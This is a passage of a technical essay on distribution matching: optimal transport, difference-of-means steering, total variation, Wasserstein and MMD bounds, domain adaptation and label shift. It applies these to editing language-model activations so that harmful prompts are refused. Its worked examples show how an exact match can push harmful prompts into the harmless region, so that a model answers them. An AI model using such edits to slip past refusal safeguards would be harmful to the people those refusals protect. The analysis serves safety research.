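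More detailed totals narrow the range. Suppose the overall totals are the same as before, but we also know that 12 of the 100 requests concern explosives, that these include all 10 harmful requests, and that the model refuses 10 of the 12 and nothing else. At most 2 of the 12 go unrefused, so the model refuses at least 8 of the 10 harmful requests and its accuracy is at least 96%. *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026) derives the general version, which applies the bounds within each group of cases and then averages them. If every group contains only requests that deserve the same response, as when somebody has labelled them, the groups' refusal rates determine the accuracy exactly.

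Shrestha and colleagues use a bell curve to illustrate the ambiguity for continuous quantities such as activations. Reflecting every point about the mean μ, so that x becomes 2μ − x, moves every point except the mean but leaves the distribution unchanged. A developer looking for the correct map can therefore find one that reflects each input before applying the correct map, and it matches the target distribution just as well.

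In one experiment by Shrestha and colleagues, the network has to rotate handwritten digits by 90 degrees, so the right answer is obvious. Six established methods that had neither known pairs nor digit labels produced errors between 0.60 and 0.81, often because they turned one digit into another. Shrestha and colleagues' own method, with one known pair, had an error of 0.20. For the harder task of turning sketches into rotated photographs of shoes, they used ten pairs, because real images satisfy the assumptions of their one-pair theorem only approximately. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) proves that the older remedy, matching several conditional distributions, can also single out the intended map.

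### The cheapest pairing and the correct one

Optimal transport selects one coupling from the many, but it selects the one with the lowest transport cost, which need not be the correct one. Suppose that a developer wants to replace two of a model's states, which lie at 0 and 1 on a line. The correct replacement for the state at 0 is at 3, and the one for the state at 1 is at 2.

| Pairing | Squared distance | Distance | Square root of distance |
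|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 0 to 3, 1 to 2 | 9 + 1 = 10 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1.73 + 1 = 2.73 |
| Wrong: 0 to 2, 1 to 3 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83 |

Minimising squared distance pairs both states with the wrong replacements. With plain distance, the two possible pairings tie. The square root of distance favours the correct pairing, but only by luck, because none of these measures contains information about which replacement is correct. On a line, squared distance always favours the pairing that keeps the points in order, so it picks the wrong pairing whenever the correct one changes their order.

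Steering with the difference of means makes the same mistake here. The average of 0 and 1 is 0.5 and the average of 2 and 3 is 2.5, so the developer adds 2 to each state. The results, 2 and 3, match the reference population but are wrong for both states. The average movement doesn't reveal the error either, since the correct movements of 3 and 1 also average 2. *One Vector or Many?* proves that for methods that pair clusters of activations, the movements, weighted by cluster size, always average to the difference of means, however the plan pairs the clusters.

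Abdullaev and colleagues pair clusters by squared distance and describe optimal transport as the "least disruptive" way to align two populations of activations. That is a sensible default if the nearest harmless cluster is usually the right counterpart for a harmful one. Whether it is depends on how the model arranges its activations and can't be determined from the transport cost.

Biologists face the same difficulty when they study how cells develop. Measuring a cell's gene activity destroys it, so they only have snapshots of different cells at different times and must infer which early state leads to which later one. *CellBRIDGE* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example with three clusters in a row, where the outer two swap sides as they move. The true pairing has an average squared distance of 26.7. Moving every cluster straight across gives an average of only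 16, so ordinary optimal transport selects that pairing and gets two of the three clusters wrong.

Their remedy adds a second cost for pairings that change the relations between clusters. In the example, the middle cluster sends one kind of signal to the left cluster and another kind to the right one. The true pairing preserves this pattern, so it has the lowest total cost once the second cost has more than half of the weight. Individual points within each cluster can still be paired wrongly. The second cost also depends on the relations staying similar in the case at hand. It usually helped on real data, but it brought no improvement for mouse embryos observed six days apart, because the signalling patterns had changed too much in that time.

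Optimal transport can be very accurate when the distance it minimises is informative. *HOT-POT* (2026) used it to match facial landmarks between camera images where the true pairs were known. With a distance based on the cameras' lines of sight, it made 284 errors, compared with 809 for a simpler matching method. On a smaller sample it made none, compared with 96. A different geometric distance gave worse results because it hardly separated points on one face from points on another.

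The shapes of the two populations can also provide some information about which items match. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, took representations of images from one model and representations of captions from another, without any known image–caption pairs. They searched for a pairing and a rotation (or reflection) that together would align the two sets of points. After alignment, on average, 15.4% of the candidates lay closer to an item than its true match did. Chance would give 50%, and CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs, achieves 0.06%. The method found roughly the right region but rarely the right item, and it worked best where the two sets already had similar geometry.

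This result is evidence against always assuming the worst case. Far fewer rotations can match two populations with a distinctive, lopsided shape than two round ones. But the shape limits the pairings only because the map is restricted to rotations and reflections. A flexible network that bends the space freely can match the same two populations with almost any pairing.

### What an approximate match guarantees

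So far the match has been exact, which no developer achieves. If the other three premises hold, how much bad behaviour a small mismatch can allow depends on the distance used to measure the mismatch.

#### Total variation

Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, define the total variation distance as the largest difference between the probabilities that two populations give to the same set. It is what the discriminator's divergence becomes when the discriminator may use any rule at all. The bad set B is one of the sets in question, so

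$$P(B)\ \le\ Q(B)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

If the reference population contains 0.2% bad behaviour and the total variation distance is 1%, the model behaves badly on at most 1.2% of inputs, and on exactly 1.2% if the whole mismatch is extra bad behaviour. Gibbs and Su also give an equivalent definition of the distance in terms of couplings, as the smallest share of probability mass that must be left without an identical partner when the two distributions are paired.

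Total variation gives the bound that a developer would want, but it is very hard to measure. Two samples of activations normally have no points in common, so the distance between the samples is at its maximum of 1 even if the populations are identical. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) attributes the problem to the enormous class of functions that total variation covers, and concludes that estimating it requires assumptions about the distributions. A guarantee needs an upper limit on the distance, but a trained discriminator gives only a lower limit. If it classifies 52% of an equal mix correctly, apart from sampling error, the total variation distance is at least 0.04.

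#### The Wasserstein distance

Let W be the Wasserstein distance between P and Q. The optimal coupling pairs each model state with a partner in the reference population, at an average distance of W. At most a share W/m of the mass can be m or more away from its partner, because a larger share would by itself raise the average above W. (This is Markov's inequality, which Gibbs and Su use in the same way to relate the Wasserstein distance to another metric.) A state that is at least m away from every reference state is also at least m away from its partner, so such states make up at most W/m of the mass.

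To turn this into a statement about behaviour, the developer needs a margin m such that every state less than m away from a reference state leads to good behaviour. The model then behaves badly on at most a fraction W/m of inputs. If W is 0.1 and the margin is 2, that is 5%. If the margin is only 0.05, W/m is 2, so the bound doesn't rule out bad behaviour on every input. The bound can be exact, as in the earlier case where one point in a thousand moves by 100. There W is 0.1, and a margin of 100 gives W/m = 0.001. The margin depends on the layers that turn a state into a response, and it can't be learned by measuring W.

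Without a margin, behaviour can differ greatly between two populations even when the Wasserstein distance between them is tiny. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives the example of a population between 0 and 1 with density 1 + sin(2πnx), which consists of n denser stripes alternating with sparser ones. For n = 1,000, its Wasserstein distance from the uniform distribution is only about 0.00016, because mass only has to move between neighbouring stripes. Yet the denser stripes hold 82% of its mass and only 50% of the uniform distribution's. If a network refused exactly the inputs in those stripes, its refusal rate would differ by 32 percentage points between the two populations.

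#### MMD

The functions whose averages MMD compares are, as *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) specifies, those with a norm of at most 1. The norm is a number that the kernel assigns to a function, and it grows with the function's size and roughness. For any function g in the kernel's class, it follows that

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_P[g]-\mathbb{E}_Q[g]\bigr|\ \le\ \lVert g\rVert\cdot \mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)$$

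The inequality doesn't cover the function that equals 1 on B and 0 elsewhere, since functions with jumps lie outside the Gaussian kernel's class. (So do constant functions on any region with an interior, as *Stationary MMD Points* (2025) notes, but their averages agree anyway.)

A smooth function that lies above the one with the jump can replace it. Suppose that bad behaviour occurs at a single state b, and let g(x) be the Gaussian similarity between x and b. This function has norm 1, is never negative, and equals 1 at b, so its average under P is at least the share of mass at b. If every reference state is at least 3σ away from b, its average under Q is at most 0.011. With an MMD of 0.05 (an MMD² of 0.0025), the model can therefore have at most 6.1% of its mass at b. For a large bad region, the developer needs a sum of many such functions, and the norm of the sum usually grows with their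 number. In thousands of dimensions, covering even a modest region takes an enormous number of them, so the bound soon exceeds 100%.

#### From an average rate to one input

Each of these bounds limits only the average failure rate over the population, e. Let p be the probability of one particular input. If the model fails on it with probability q, that input alone contributes p × q to the average. So q is at most e/p, and since no probability exceeds 1,

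$$q\ \le\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{e}{p}\right)$$

If a model fails on 0.1% of its traffic, it can fail at most 1% of the time on a request that makes up 10% of that traffic, and at most 10% of the time on one that makes up 1%. It can fail every time on a request that makes up 0.1% or less.

The same calculation applies to groups of inputs. If 10% of requests are harmful, an overall error rate of 0.1% means the model answers at most 1% of them. If only one request in 2,000 is harmful, the model can answer them all and still have an overall error rate of 0.05%.

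To guarantee a failure rate below 1% on a request with a probability of one in a million, a developer would need an average failure rate below one in 100 million.

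## Misaligned conditionals: matched representations with the wrong labels

The bounds in the previous section assume that we can tell from a representation or reply alone whether the model has behaved well. In domain adaptation, where behaving well means giving an input its correct label, this assumption fails when matched source and target representations have different correct labels. With such misaligned conditionals, a classifier can be right on every source input and wrong on every target input, and we can't detect the failure from the match or the source error.

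### The classical bound

Ben-David and colleagues published the theorem behind domain adaptation in 2007. Let ε_S(h) be the share of source inputs that a classifier h gets wrong, and ε_T(h) the share of target inputs. Apart from an allowance for finite samples, every classifier in the available class satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\ \le\ \varepsilon_S(h)+d(S,T)+\lambda^*,\qquad \lambda^*=\min_{h'}\,\bigl[\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')\bigr]$$

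The divergence d(S,T) is the largest gap, over all pairs of available classifiers, between how often the pair disagrees on the source and on the target. The joint error λ* is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier can reach.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that reaches λ*. If h gets a target input wrong, either h* gets it wrong too or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most d(S,T). On the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

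Matching methods, as Zhao and colleagues point out, minimise the first two terms. Calculating λ* would take target labels, which the developer doesn't have.

Ignoring λ* is unsafe because training the encoder can raise it. The classifiers in the theorem work on the representation, so λ* depends on the encoder. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, recommends adversarial alignment only where some representation keeps label information and discards domain information. Otherwise, training may lower the divergence while increasing λ*.

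A large λ* loosens the upper bound on the target error and also raises a lower bound. No classifier's source and target errors can add up to less than λ*, so the target error is at least λ* − ε_S(h). If the match is perfect, the source error is 2% and λ* is 30%, the target error must lie between 28% and 32%. If the source error is zero as well, every term in the upper bound that can be measured during training is zero, and the target error is exactly λ*, which can't be measured during training.

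### Two populations that match with opposite labels

Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in which matching raises λ* from 0 to 1. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with correct label 1 above −1/2 and 0 below it. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with correct label 1 below 3/2 and 0 above it. Before matching, λ* is 0 because a classifier that gives label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, and label 0 elsewhere, is right on every input in both domains.

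Suppose an encoder adds 1 to each source input and subtracts 1 from each target input. Both populations are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions match exactly, but their labels run in opposite directions.

| Domain | Input | Representation | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Target | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Source | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Target | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

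Any label a classifier gives to the representation 0.2 is right in one domain and wrong in the other. The same holds at every other point, so any classifier's source and target errors add up to 1. A classifier with a source error of 1% has a target error of 99%, and further training on the source makes it worse on the target.

The classical bound remains true but is useless here, both before and after matching. Before matching, λ* is 0 and the divergence is 1, because an interval that covers only the source and another that covers neither domain disagree on every source input and on no target input. After matching, the divergence is 0 and λ* is 1. The two terms still add up to 1, but the total now comes from λ*, which can't be measured during training as the divergence can.

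An encoder that replaces each target input x by 2 − x would have solved the problem. It sends the target inputs 1.2 and 1.8 to 0.8 and 0.2, where their labels agree with those of the source. The two populations again match exactly and the source error can again be zero, so the training objective gives both encoders the same score.

To make the missing condition explicit, Zhao and colleagues proved another bound:

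$$\varepsilon_T(h)\ \le\ \varepsilon_S(h)+\tilde d(S,T)+\min\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_S|f_S-f_T|,\ \mathbb{E}_T|f_S-f_T|\bigr\}$$

Here f_S and f_T give the correct label at each point in the source and target domains, and the divergence is a slight variant of the earlier one. The last term measures how often f_S and f_T differ, averaged over whichever domain gives the lower figure. In the matched example they differ everywhere, so the term is 1. If they differed at 10% of the matched points, a classifier with no source error would mislabel exactly 10% of target inputs.

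Unlike λ*, this term doesn't depend on which classifiers are available, but estimating it also takes target labels. (The paper's lower bound, which concerns domains with different proportions of labels, is zero here because half of the inputs in each domain have label 1.)

### Two variables that unlabelled data can't tell apart

Johansson and colleagues give an example in which the encoder does the same thing to every input, so the failure can't be blamed on treating the two domains differently, as it might be in the interval example. Each input is a point (x₁, x₂) in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. In both domains, the correct label is 1 if x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. The two coordinates always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target.

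The encoder may keep only one of the two coordinates. Both x₁ and x₂ are spread evenly from −1 to 1 in each domain, so either choice gives an exact match. Either choice also allows a classifier with no source error. If the encoder keeps x₂, the classifier gives label 1 to positive values. If it keeps x₁, the classifier has to give label 1 to *negative* values, because x₁ is negative in the source exactly when x₂ is positive. (The paper prints the same threshold for both coordinates, but the one for x₁ has to be reversed.)

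| Domain | x₁ | x₂ | Correct label | Label from x₂ | Label from x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | − | + | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | + | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target | + | + | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Target | − | − | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The classifier that uses x₂ has a target error of 0, and the one that uses x₁ has a target error of 1. The training objective, source error plus distance between the populations, is zero for both.

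In *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) call a feature like x₁ label-flipping because its correlation with a label is positive in one domain and negative in the other. They proved that the problem also occurs with more than two labels. Even if every label is equally common in both domains, an exact match can align the source representations of one label with the target representations of another. For example, a digit classifier that is perfect on the source would have a target error of 20% if the match swapped two of the ten digits, and 100% if it moved every digit to another digit's place.

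A better matching method, a stronger discriminator or more data of the same kind wouldn't solve this, because the data don't determine the correct target labels. In a second world where the correct label is 1 whenever x₁ is negative, the labelled source data would be the same, since x₁ is negative there whenever x₂ is positive. The unlabelled target data would be the same too, but every correct target label would be reversed. Any procedure that uses only these data must therefore give the same target labels in both worlds, so its error rates in the two worlds add up to 1.

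In both worlds, a representation exists that matches the domains exactly and determines every correct label. Johansson and colleagues emphasise that even the strong assumption that such a representation exists is not enough for successful adaptation by matching or any other method. In the two-variable example, a single labelled target input would show which of the two rules is right, because the rules disagree on every target input.

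### How merging inputs creates the failure

Labels can conflict after matching even when one rule gives the correct label in both domains, because the encoder merges different inputs. Suppose the source consists of film reviews and the target of car reviews. "The plot is unpredictable" is usually praise, while "the steering is unpredictable" is a complaint, and anyone who reads the whole sentence can tell which is which. An encoder that hides the domain has to drop "plot" and "steering". This leaves "unpredictable", which goes with a good review in the source and a bad one in the target.

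For an encoder φ that sends several inputs to the same representation z, the chance that the correct label is 1 is an average over those inputs:

$$P_T(Y=1\mid z)=\frac{\sum_{x:\,\phi(x)=z}P(Y=1\mid x)\,P_T(x)}{\sum_{x:\,\phi(x)=z}P_T(x)}$$

The chance of label 1 for each full input, P(Y = 1 | x), is the same in both domains, but the weights P_T(x) differ from those in the source because they depend on how common each input is in the target. If 90% of the source inputs at z have label 1 but only 10% of the target inputs there do, a classifier that predicts label 1 at z is wrong on 10% of those source inputs and 90% of those target inputs. In the two-variable example, keeping only x₁ gives the source input (−0.5, 0.5) and the target input (−0.5, −0.5) the same representation, although they have opposite labels.

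An encoder that sends every input to a different point avoids this problem, but its representations have the same distribution in both domains only if the inputs already did. Matching two populations that differ therefore requires merging some inputs into the same point. How well the classifier does on the target depends on whether the merged inputs should have the same label, and the distance between the populations contains no information about that.

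Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, write that the relation between representation and label stays the same across domains if and only if the encoder is one-to-one. This condition is too strict for a particular pair of domains. An encoder that keeps only x₂ merges infinitely many inputs, yet the classifier makes no mistakes because inputs that are merged together have the same label. A one-to-one encoder preserves the relation for every possible pair of domains.

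Johansson and colleagues suggest penalizing the encoder for losing information needed to reconstruct the input. They expect this to reduce harmful merging but can't measure the remaining harm, which depends on target labels. The penalty also makes the domains' representations harder to match, since a representation that allows full reconstruction of an input also reveals the input's domain.

#### When the source already covers the target

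Matching is unnecessary if the supports overlap enough, meaning every kind of input in the target is also reasonably common in the source. Suppose 90% of the source photos were taken by day and 10% at night, with the proportions reversed in the target and no other differences. A classifier gets 1% of day photos and 20% of night photos wrong, so its source error is 2.9%. Weighting each night photo by 9 and each day photo by 1/9 gives 18.1%, its exact target error. The developer can calculate this without target labels, and can also train the classifier on the reweighted photos.

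Johansson and colleagues therefore proposed a bound that penalises missing coverage instead of any difference in distribution. Under this bound, the target error is at most the reweighted source error, plus a penalty for target representations in regions where the source has too few, plus an unobservable term for the error added when the representation merges different inputs. They also show that ordinary distances between distributions can rank problems in the wrong order. In their examples, MMD with a Gaussian kernel is smaller when the source leaves part of the target uncovered than when it covers the whole target.

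Full coverage is rare when inputs have many dimensions. If the source consists of ordinary requests and the target includes a new kind of attack, reweighting the source cannot show how the classifier would handle the attack.

### Why matching often works anyway

Defenders of matching can fairly reply that these examples are contrived and that the methods often work in practice. A standard benchmark uses plain handwritten digits as the source and handwritten digits over colour photographs as the target. Johansson and colleagues report that training on the source alone gives a target accuracy above 55%. Adding unlabelled target images raises this to more than 80%, and training with target labels gives more than 95%.

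Adversarial alignment can also help on messier data. *MASH-Bench* (2026) takes classifiers that rate the risk level of mass-shooting incidents and tests them on records from a second source, where "Unknown" dominates the features. Reweighting the training data and matching the features' covariances both failed. A domain-adversarial network found some of the highest-risk incidents, although its best version still missed more than half (recall was 0.47). The paper attributes this partial success to some features carrying information about risk in both sources. That is the condition in *From Approximation to Emergence*, and the evidence that it held came from target labels.

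Success on benchmarks is evidence that label flips are not the usual outcome, at least on similar tasks. In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) criticise the classical bounds for giving too much weight to hard but rare cases. They assume instead that the learner knows how likely each combination of source, target and labelling rule is. They measure a task's difficulty by how uncertain the target labels remain after the learner has seen the data, and prove that this uncertainty sets a lower limit on any method's average error.

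In the two-variable example, if both rules are equally likely, one bit of uncertainty remains for each target input, and every method has an average error of 50%. If experience with similar tasks makes the x₂ rule nine times as likely as the other, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, and a method that always chooses x₂ has an average error of 10%. This is an average over tasks, and in one task out of ten the method gets every target input wrong. The odds have to come from outside the data.

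#### Clusters that follow the labels

The resemblance between images with the same label across domains explains the digit benchmark better than overlapping support, which can't explain it because digits on colour photographs never appear in the source. *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) developed this idea for contrastive pre-training, in which an encoder learns to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image, such as crops or recoloured copies. The encoder learns from unlabelled images of both domains, and a classifier then learns from labelled source images.

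Their simplest example has four images: a clock and a butterfly, each as a sketch (source) and as a photo (target). There are three ways to split them into two pairs. One separates clocks from butterflies, and another separates sketches from photos. The third puts the clock sketch with the butterfly photo, and the butterfly sketch with the clock photo. A feature based on this third split would classify both sketches correctly and both photos wrongly, like x₁ above.

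Shen and colleagues assume that altering an image is more likely to blur only its class or only its domain than to blur both at once. A close crop of a clock photo may look like part of a butterfly photo, or like a clock sketch, but seldom like a butterfly sketch. So the links between images that differ in both class and domain are the weakest. The harmful split keeps those links and cuts all the stronger ones, so an encoder that can represent only two of the three splits leaves this one out. A classifier trained on sketches then relies on the split between clocks and butterflies, which also works for photos.

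Predictions based on the assumption held on real images. Estimates of how strongly classes and domains are linked explained most of the variation in target accuracy across 12 pairs of domains (R² = 0.78). When Shen and colleagues chose pre-training images to worsen these links, accuracy fell by 4% to 16% compared with random selections of the same size.

Contrastive pre-training did about as well as strong adversarial methods or better, even though it doesn't match the domains. On a large benchmark of photos, sketches and other styles, a classifier could tell two domains apart with 8% error from the contrastive representations, compared with 14% from the adversarial network's. So good target accuracy doesn't require an exact match. In these experiments, it depended on how the classes relate across domains.

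#### Further sources of information

Other recent work states conditions under which unlabelled target data do determine the labels. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) limits how each class may change between domains. It also requires that every class appear in the target and that no class's source distribution be a weighted combination of the others. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Ng, Li and colleagues, 2025) allows much more general changes but needs labelled data from many source domains. One of its conditions requires more than 2n domains that differ enough from each other, where n is the number of hidden factors that generate the inputs.

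Wu and colleagues also use several labelled sources to look for features whose distribution for each label is the same in every domain. Such a feature can reveal that x₁'s relationship to the label changes between domains, even if the feature predicts the label poorly. Suppose a third variable agrees with the correct label 80% of the time in both domains. When x₁ is negative, this variable equals 1 in 80% of source cases but 20% of target cases. The joint distribution of x₁ and the third variable therefore differs between the domains, although each variable's own distribution is the same in both. The joint distribution of x₂ and the third variable is the same in both domains.

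A classifier built on stable features can also show, without any target labels, that another classifier has failed. For example, the stable classifier might have a source error of 5% and the other 1%, and the two might disagree on 5% of source inputs but 60% of target inputs. If each label is as common in the target as in the source, a theorem by Wu and colleagues implies that the other classifier gets at least 46% of target inputs wrong (1% + (60% − 5%) − 2 × 5%). But the developer can check a feature's stability only across the labelled sources, and has to assume that it extends to the target.

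An easier substitute is to let the classifier label the target inputs itself and then match the two domains label by label. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026) estimates the distance between joint distributions in this way. If most of the classifier's initial labels are right, they can help keep the classes apart. In the two-variable example with x₁, however, the classifier gives label 1 to negative values in both domains, so the populations match exactly for each label even though every target label is wrong. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025) includes the error rate of such labels in its analysis and notes that a smaller distance within each group does not by itself guarantee a lower target error.

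## Label shift: when the two populations contain different proportions of cases

In the main examples of the previous section, each label was equally common in both domains, so an exact match could in principle pair every input with inputs of the same label. Under label shift, an exact match makes some errors unavoidable. If half of the source inputs are positive but only 10% of the target inputs are, subtracting one proportion from the other gives the minimum error.

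### Counting the unavoidable errors

When source and target representations have the same distribution, a classifier that works on them receives the same population of points from both domains. It therefore predicts the positive label equally often in both, say for a share s of inputs. Let p_S and p_T be the true shares of positives. In each domain, the predicted share minus the true share equals the rate of false positives minus the rate of false negatives, while the error rate is the sum of those two rates. The error rate is therefore at least as large as the gap between the predicted and the true share, and

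$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\ \ge\ |s-p_S|+|s-p_T|\ \ge\ |p_S-p_T|$$

If 50% of source cases and 10% of target cases are positive, the source and target error rates sum to at least 40%. A classifier with no source error predicts "positive" for half of the target inputs, and at most a fifth of those predictions can be right, so its target error is at least 40%. Always answering "negative" would give a target error of 10%.

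For more than two labels, the total variation distance between the label distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences between the labels' shares) replaces |p_S − p_T|. If the representations match approximately, the predicted shares can differ by at most the total variation distance between the representation distributions, so the bound falls by that distance. With a distance of 5%, the error rates in the example still sum to at least 35%.

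This is only a lower limit. In the reversed-label example, half of the inputs in each domain were positive, so the limit was zero, yet the two error rates summed to 100%.

### The information-theoretic bound

Zhao and colleagues proved a bound of the same kind with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If an item is drawn from an equal mix of two populations, the divergence is the average information, in bits, that the item provides about which population it came from. It runs from 0 for identical populations to 1 for populations with no overlap. Its square root, d_JS, behaves like an ordinary distance, so the distance between two populations is never more than the sum of their distances to a third.

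The proof takes a detour from the true source labels to the predicted source labels, on to the predicted target labels, and from there to the true target labels. The first and last steps are each no longer than the square root of that domain's error rate. The middle step is no longer than the distance between the representations, because computing a prediction from a representation can't add information about the domain. Rearranging and squaring gives

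$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\ \ge\ \tfrac12\bigl(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\bigr)^2$$

where Y stands for the true labels and Z for the representations, and the labels must be at least as far apart as the representations. For an exact match the second distance is zero.

| Positives in source | Positives in target | Minimum total error by counting | Minimum total error from the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
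| 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 7.3% |
| 90% | 10% | 80% | 26.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

When the match is exact, the bound from the divergence is at most half the bound from counting. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may not be the tightest.

The more general bound sets a minimum error for some approximate matches where counting sets none. Suppose the source has no positives, the target has 10%, and the representation is a single bit that equals 1 for 45% of source inputs and 55% of target inputs. The total variation distance between the representations is 10%, the same as the difference in labels, so counting gives a minimum of zero. The bound based on the divergence still gives a minimum total error of 1%. It also suits adversarial alignment, because training against an ideal discriminator minimises the same divergence. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional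 Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extended the bound from two labels to any number.

Giving each domain its own encoder doesn't avoid either bound, since both depend only on the representations that reach the shared classifier.

### Digits that the network reads worse with more training

Zhao and colleagues looked for the effect in digit recognition. They used two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS, and one of photographed house numbers, SVHN. The ten digits occur in different proportions in the three collections. The researchers reduced all images to 16 by 16 grey pixels so that the same small network could process them, then used domain-adversarial training on four pairs of source and target.

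In all four pairs, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell while source accuracy kept rising. A developer without target labels would have seen only the rising source accuracy and had no reason to stop training.

The bounds predict this decline as the match improves, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The collections also differ in appearance, and longer training might align the wrong digits for other reasons. Tachet des Combes and colleagues came closer to a controlled test. They used MNIST and USPS, each as source and as target, and discarded 70% of the source images from the first half of the classes. If the digits were otherwise equally common, those classes would make up 23% of the source and 50% of the target. If the match were exact and the classifier were perfect on the source, it would then misread at least 27% of the target images.

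They next weighted each source image so that the source matched the target's true proportions. They could apply the weights to the classification loss, the matching loss or both.

| Training on the thinned-out digits | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75.67% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 83.24% |
| Same, classification loss reweighted | 84.52% |
| Same, matching loss reweighted | 94.41% |
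| Same, both losses reweighted | 94.46% |

Almost the whole gain came from changing the target proportions used in the matching. The unweighted network's accuracy fell after a few passes through the data, and the table reports its peak. With reweighting, accuracy kept improving throughout training. Without it, the network merged digits that were over-represented in the target into digits that were under-represented there, because the proportions can match only if the surplus goes to those digits.

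### Scans that gain or lose tumours

The 2018 study of brain scans by Cohen and colleagues is an early demonstration of the same effect in image translation. They took 1,700 image slices from a synthetic MRI dataset, half of them with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. They varied the share of tumour slices in the target collection from 0% to 100% in 11 steps and used three training methods at each step, which produced 33 models. Their two extreme networks, one with only healthy target scans and the other with only tumours, were at the ends of this range. One of the training methods used unpaired scans, and its source collection always contained 50% tumours.

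If 20% of the scans in the target collection show tumours, matching it exactly requires changing the diagnosis of at least 30 in every 100 source scans. As the proportion of tumours in the target collection rose, a separate classifier found tumours in a larger share of the test scans converted by the unpaired network. The classifier was only 80% accurate, so the trend is more reliable than any single percentage.

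The two other methods used real pairs of scans, so their source and target collections always had the same share of tumours. In one, described earlier, the discriminator also saw the original scan. The other had no discriminator and minimised the pixel-by-pixel difference between each converted scan and its true counterpart. This second method showed the least bias, and failed clearly only when it had to convert scans with tumours after training on scans without them.

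Even where the classifier's diagnosis stayed correct across all 33 models, the converted images changed. The tumour in a scan could shrink or grow with the share of tumours in the training set, and checking only the diagnosis would have missed this. A review of cancer imaging, *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), proposes an extra loss that makes the network reproduce marked areas such as tumours faithfully, but somebody has to mark those areas first. Cohen and colleagues warn about using such images for interpretation by doctors and don't object to using them as additional training data.

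### Harmful prompts in different proportions

The same subtraction applies to an edit of a language model. Suppose a developer has a reference set of 100 prompts that the model handles well, 10 of them harmful, and wants to edit the model's activations on another 100 prompts, 50 of them harmful. Suppose also that the activations for harmful and harmless prompts occupy separate regions at the chosen layer, and that the later layers produce a refusal for any activation in the harmful region.

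| Activations | In the harmless region | In the harmful region |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set | 90 | 10 |
| Other set before the edit | 50 | 50 |
| Other set after an exact match | 90 | 10 |

Before the edit, the model handled every prompt correctly. The match moves at least 40% of the mass from the harmful region to the harmless one, so the later layers process at least 40 harmful prompts as harmless and the model answers them. In the worst case, all 50 harmful prompts move to the harmless region and 10 harmless prompts move to the harmful one, so the model handles 60 prompts wrongly.

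Matching only the means would also produce an edit where none is needed. Suppose harmless activations average 0 and harmful ones 10 along some direction. A reference set with 10% harmful prompts then has a mean of 1, and another set with 50% has a mean of 5. The difference of means is −4, although each kind of prompt produces the same activations in both sets.

A developer who knows which prompts are harmful can easily fix this by choosing 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts for the reference set too. But the mix of topics within each group can still differ. If 80% of the harmful prompts in one set concern weapons but only 20% in the other do, an exact match still has to move at least 30% of all prompts between topics. Balancing the sets by topic requires topic labels, and there is always some finer division that nobody has labelled.

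### Estimating the proportions and reweighting

A developer can estimate the label proportions in an unlabelled target by assuming that, given the label, inputs have the same distribution in both domains. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) states this assumption. Under it, positives may be rarer in the target than in the source, but they look like source positives.

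1. The developer trains a classifier on the source and measures its errors on fresh source data. Say it flags 90% of positives and 20% of negatives.
2. The classifier labels the target inputs and flags 27% of them.
3. If q is the target's share of positives, then 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.27, so q is 10%. Simply taking the flagged share as the estimate would have given 27%.
4. Each label's weight is its target share divided by its source share. For a source that is half positive, that is 0.2 for positives and 1.8 for negatives.
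5. Training matches the target to the *weighted* source, which also contains 10% positives, so the match no longer forces any errors.

The developer can use the same weights to correct the predictions of a classifier already trained on the source. If the classifier gives an input a 60% chance of being positive, the corrected odds are 0.6 × 0.2 to 0.4 × 1.8, or 0.12 to 0.72, which is a 14% chance.

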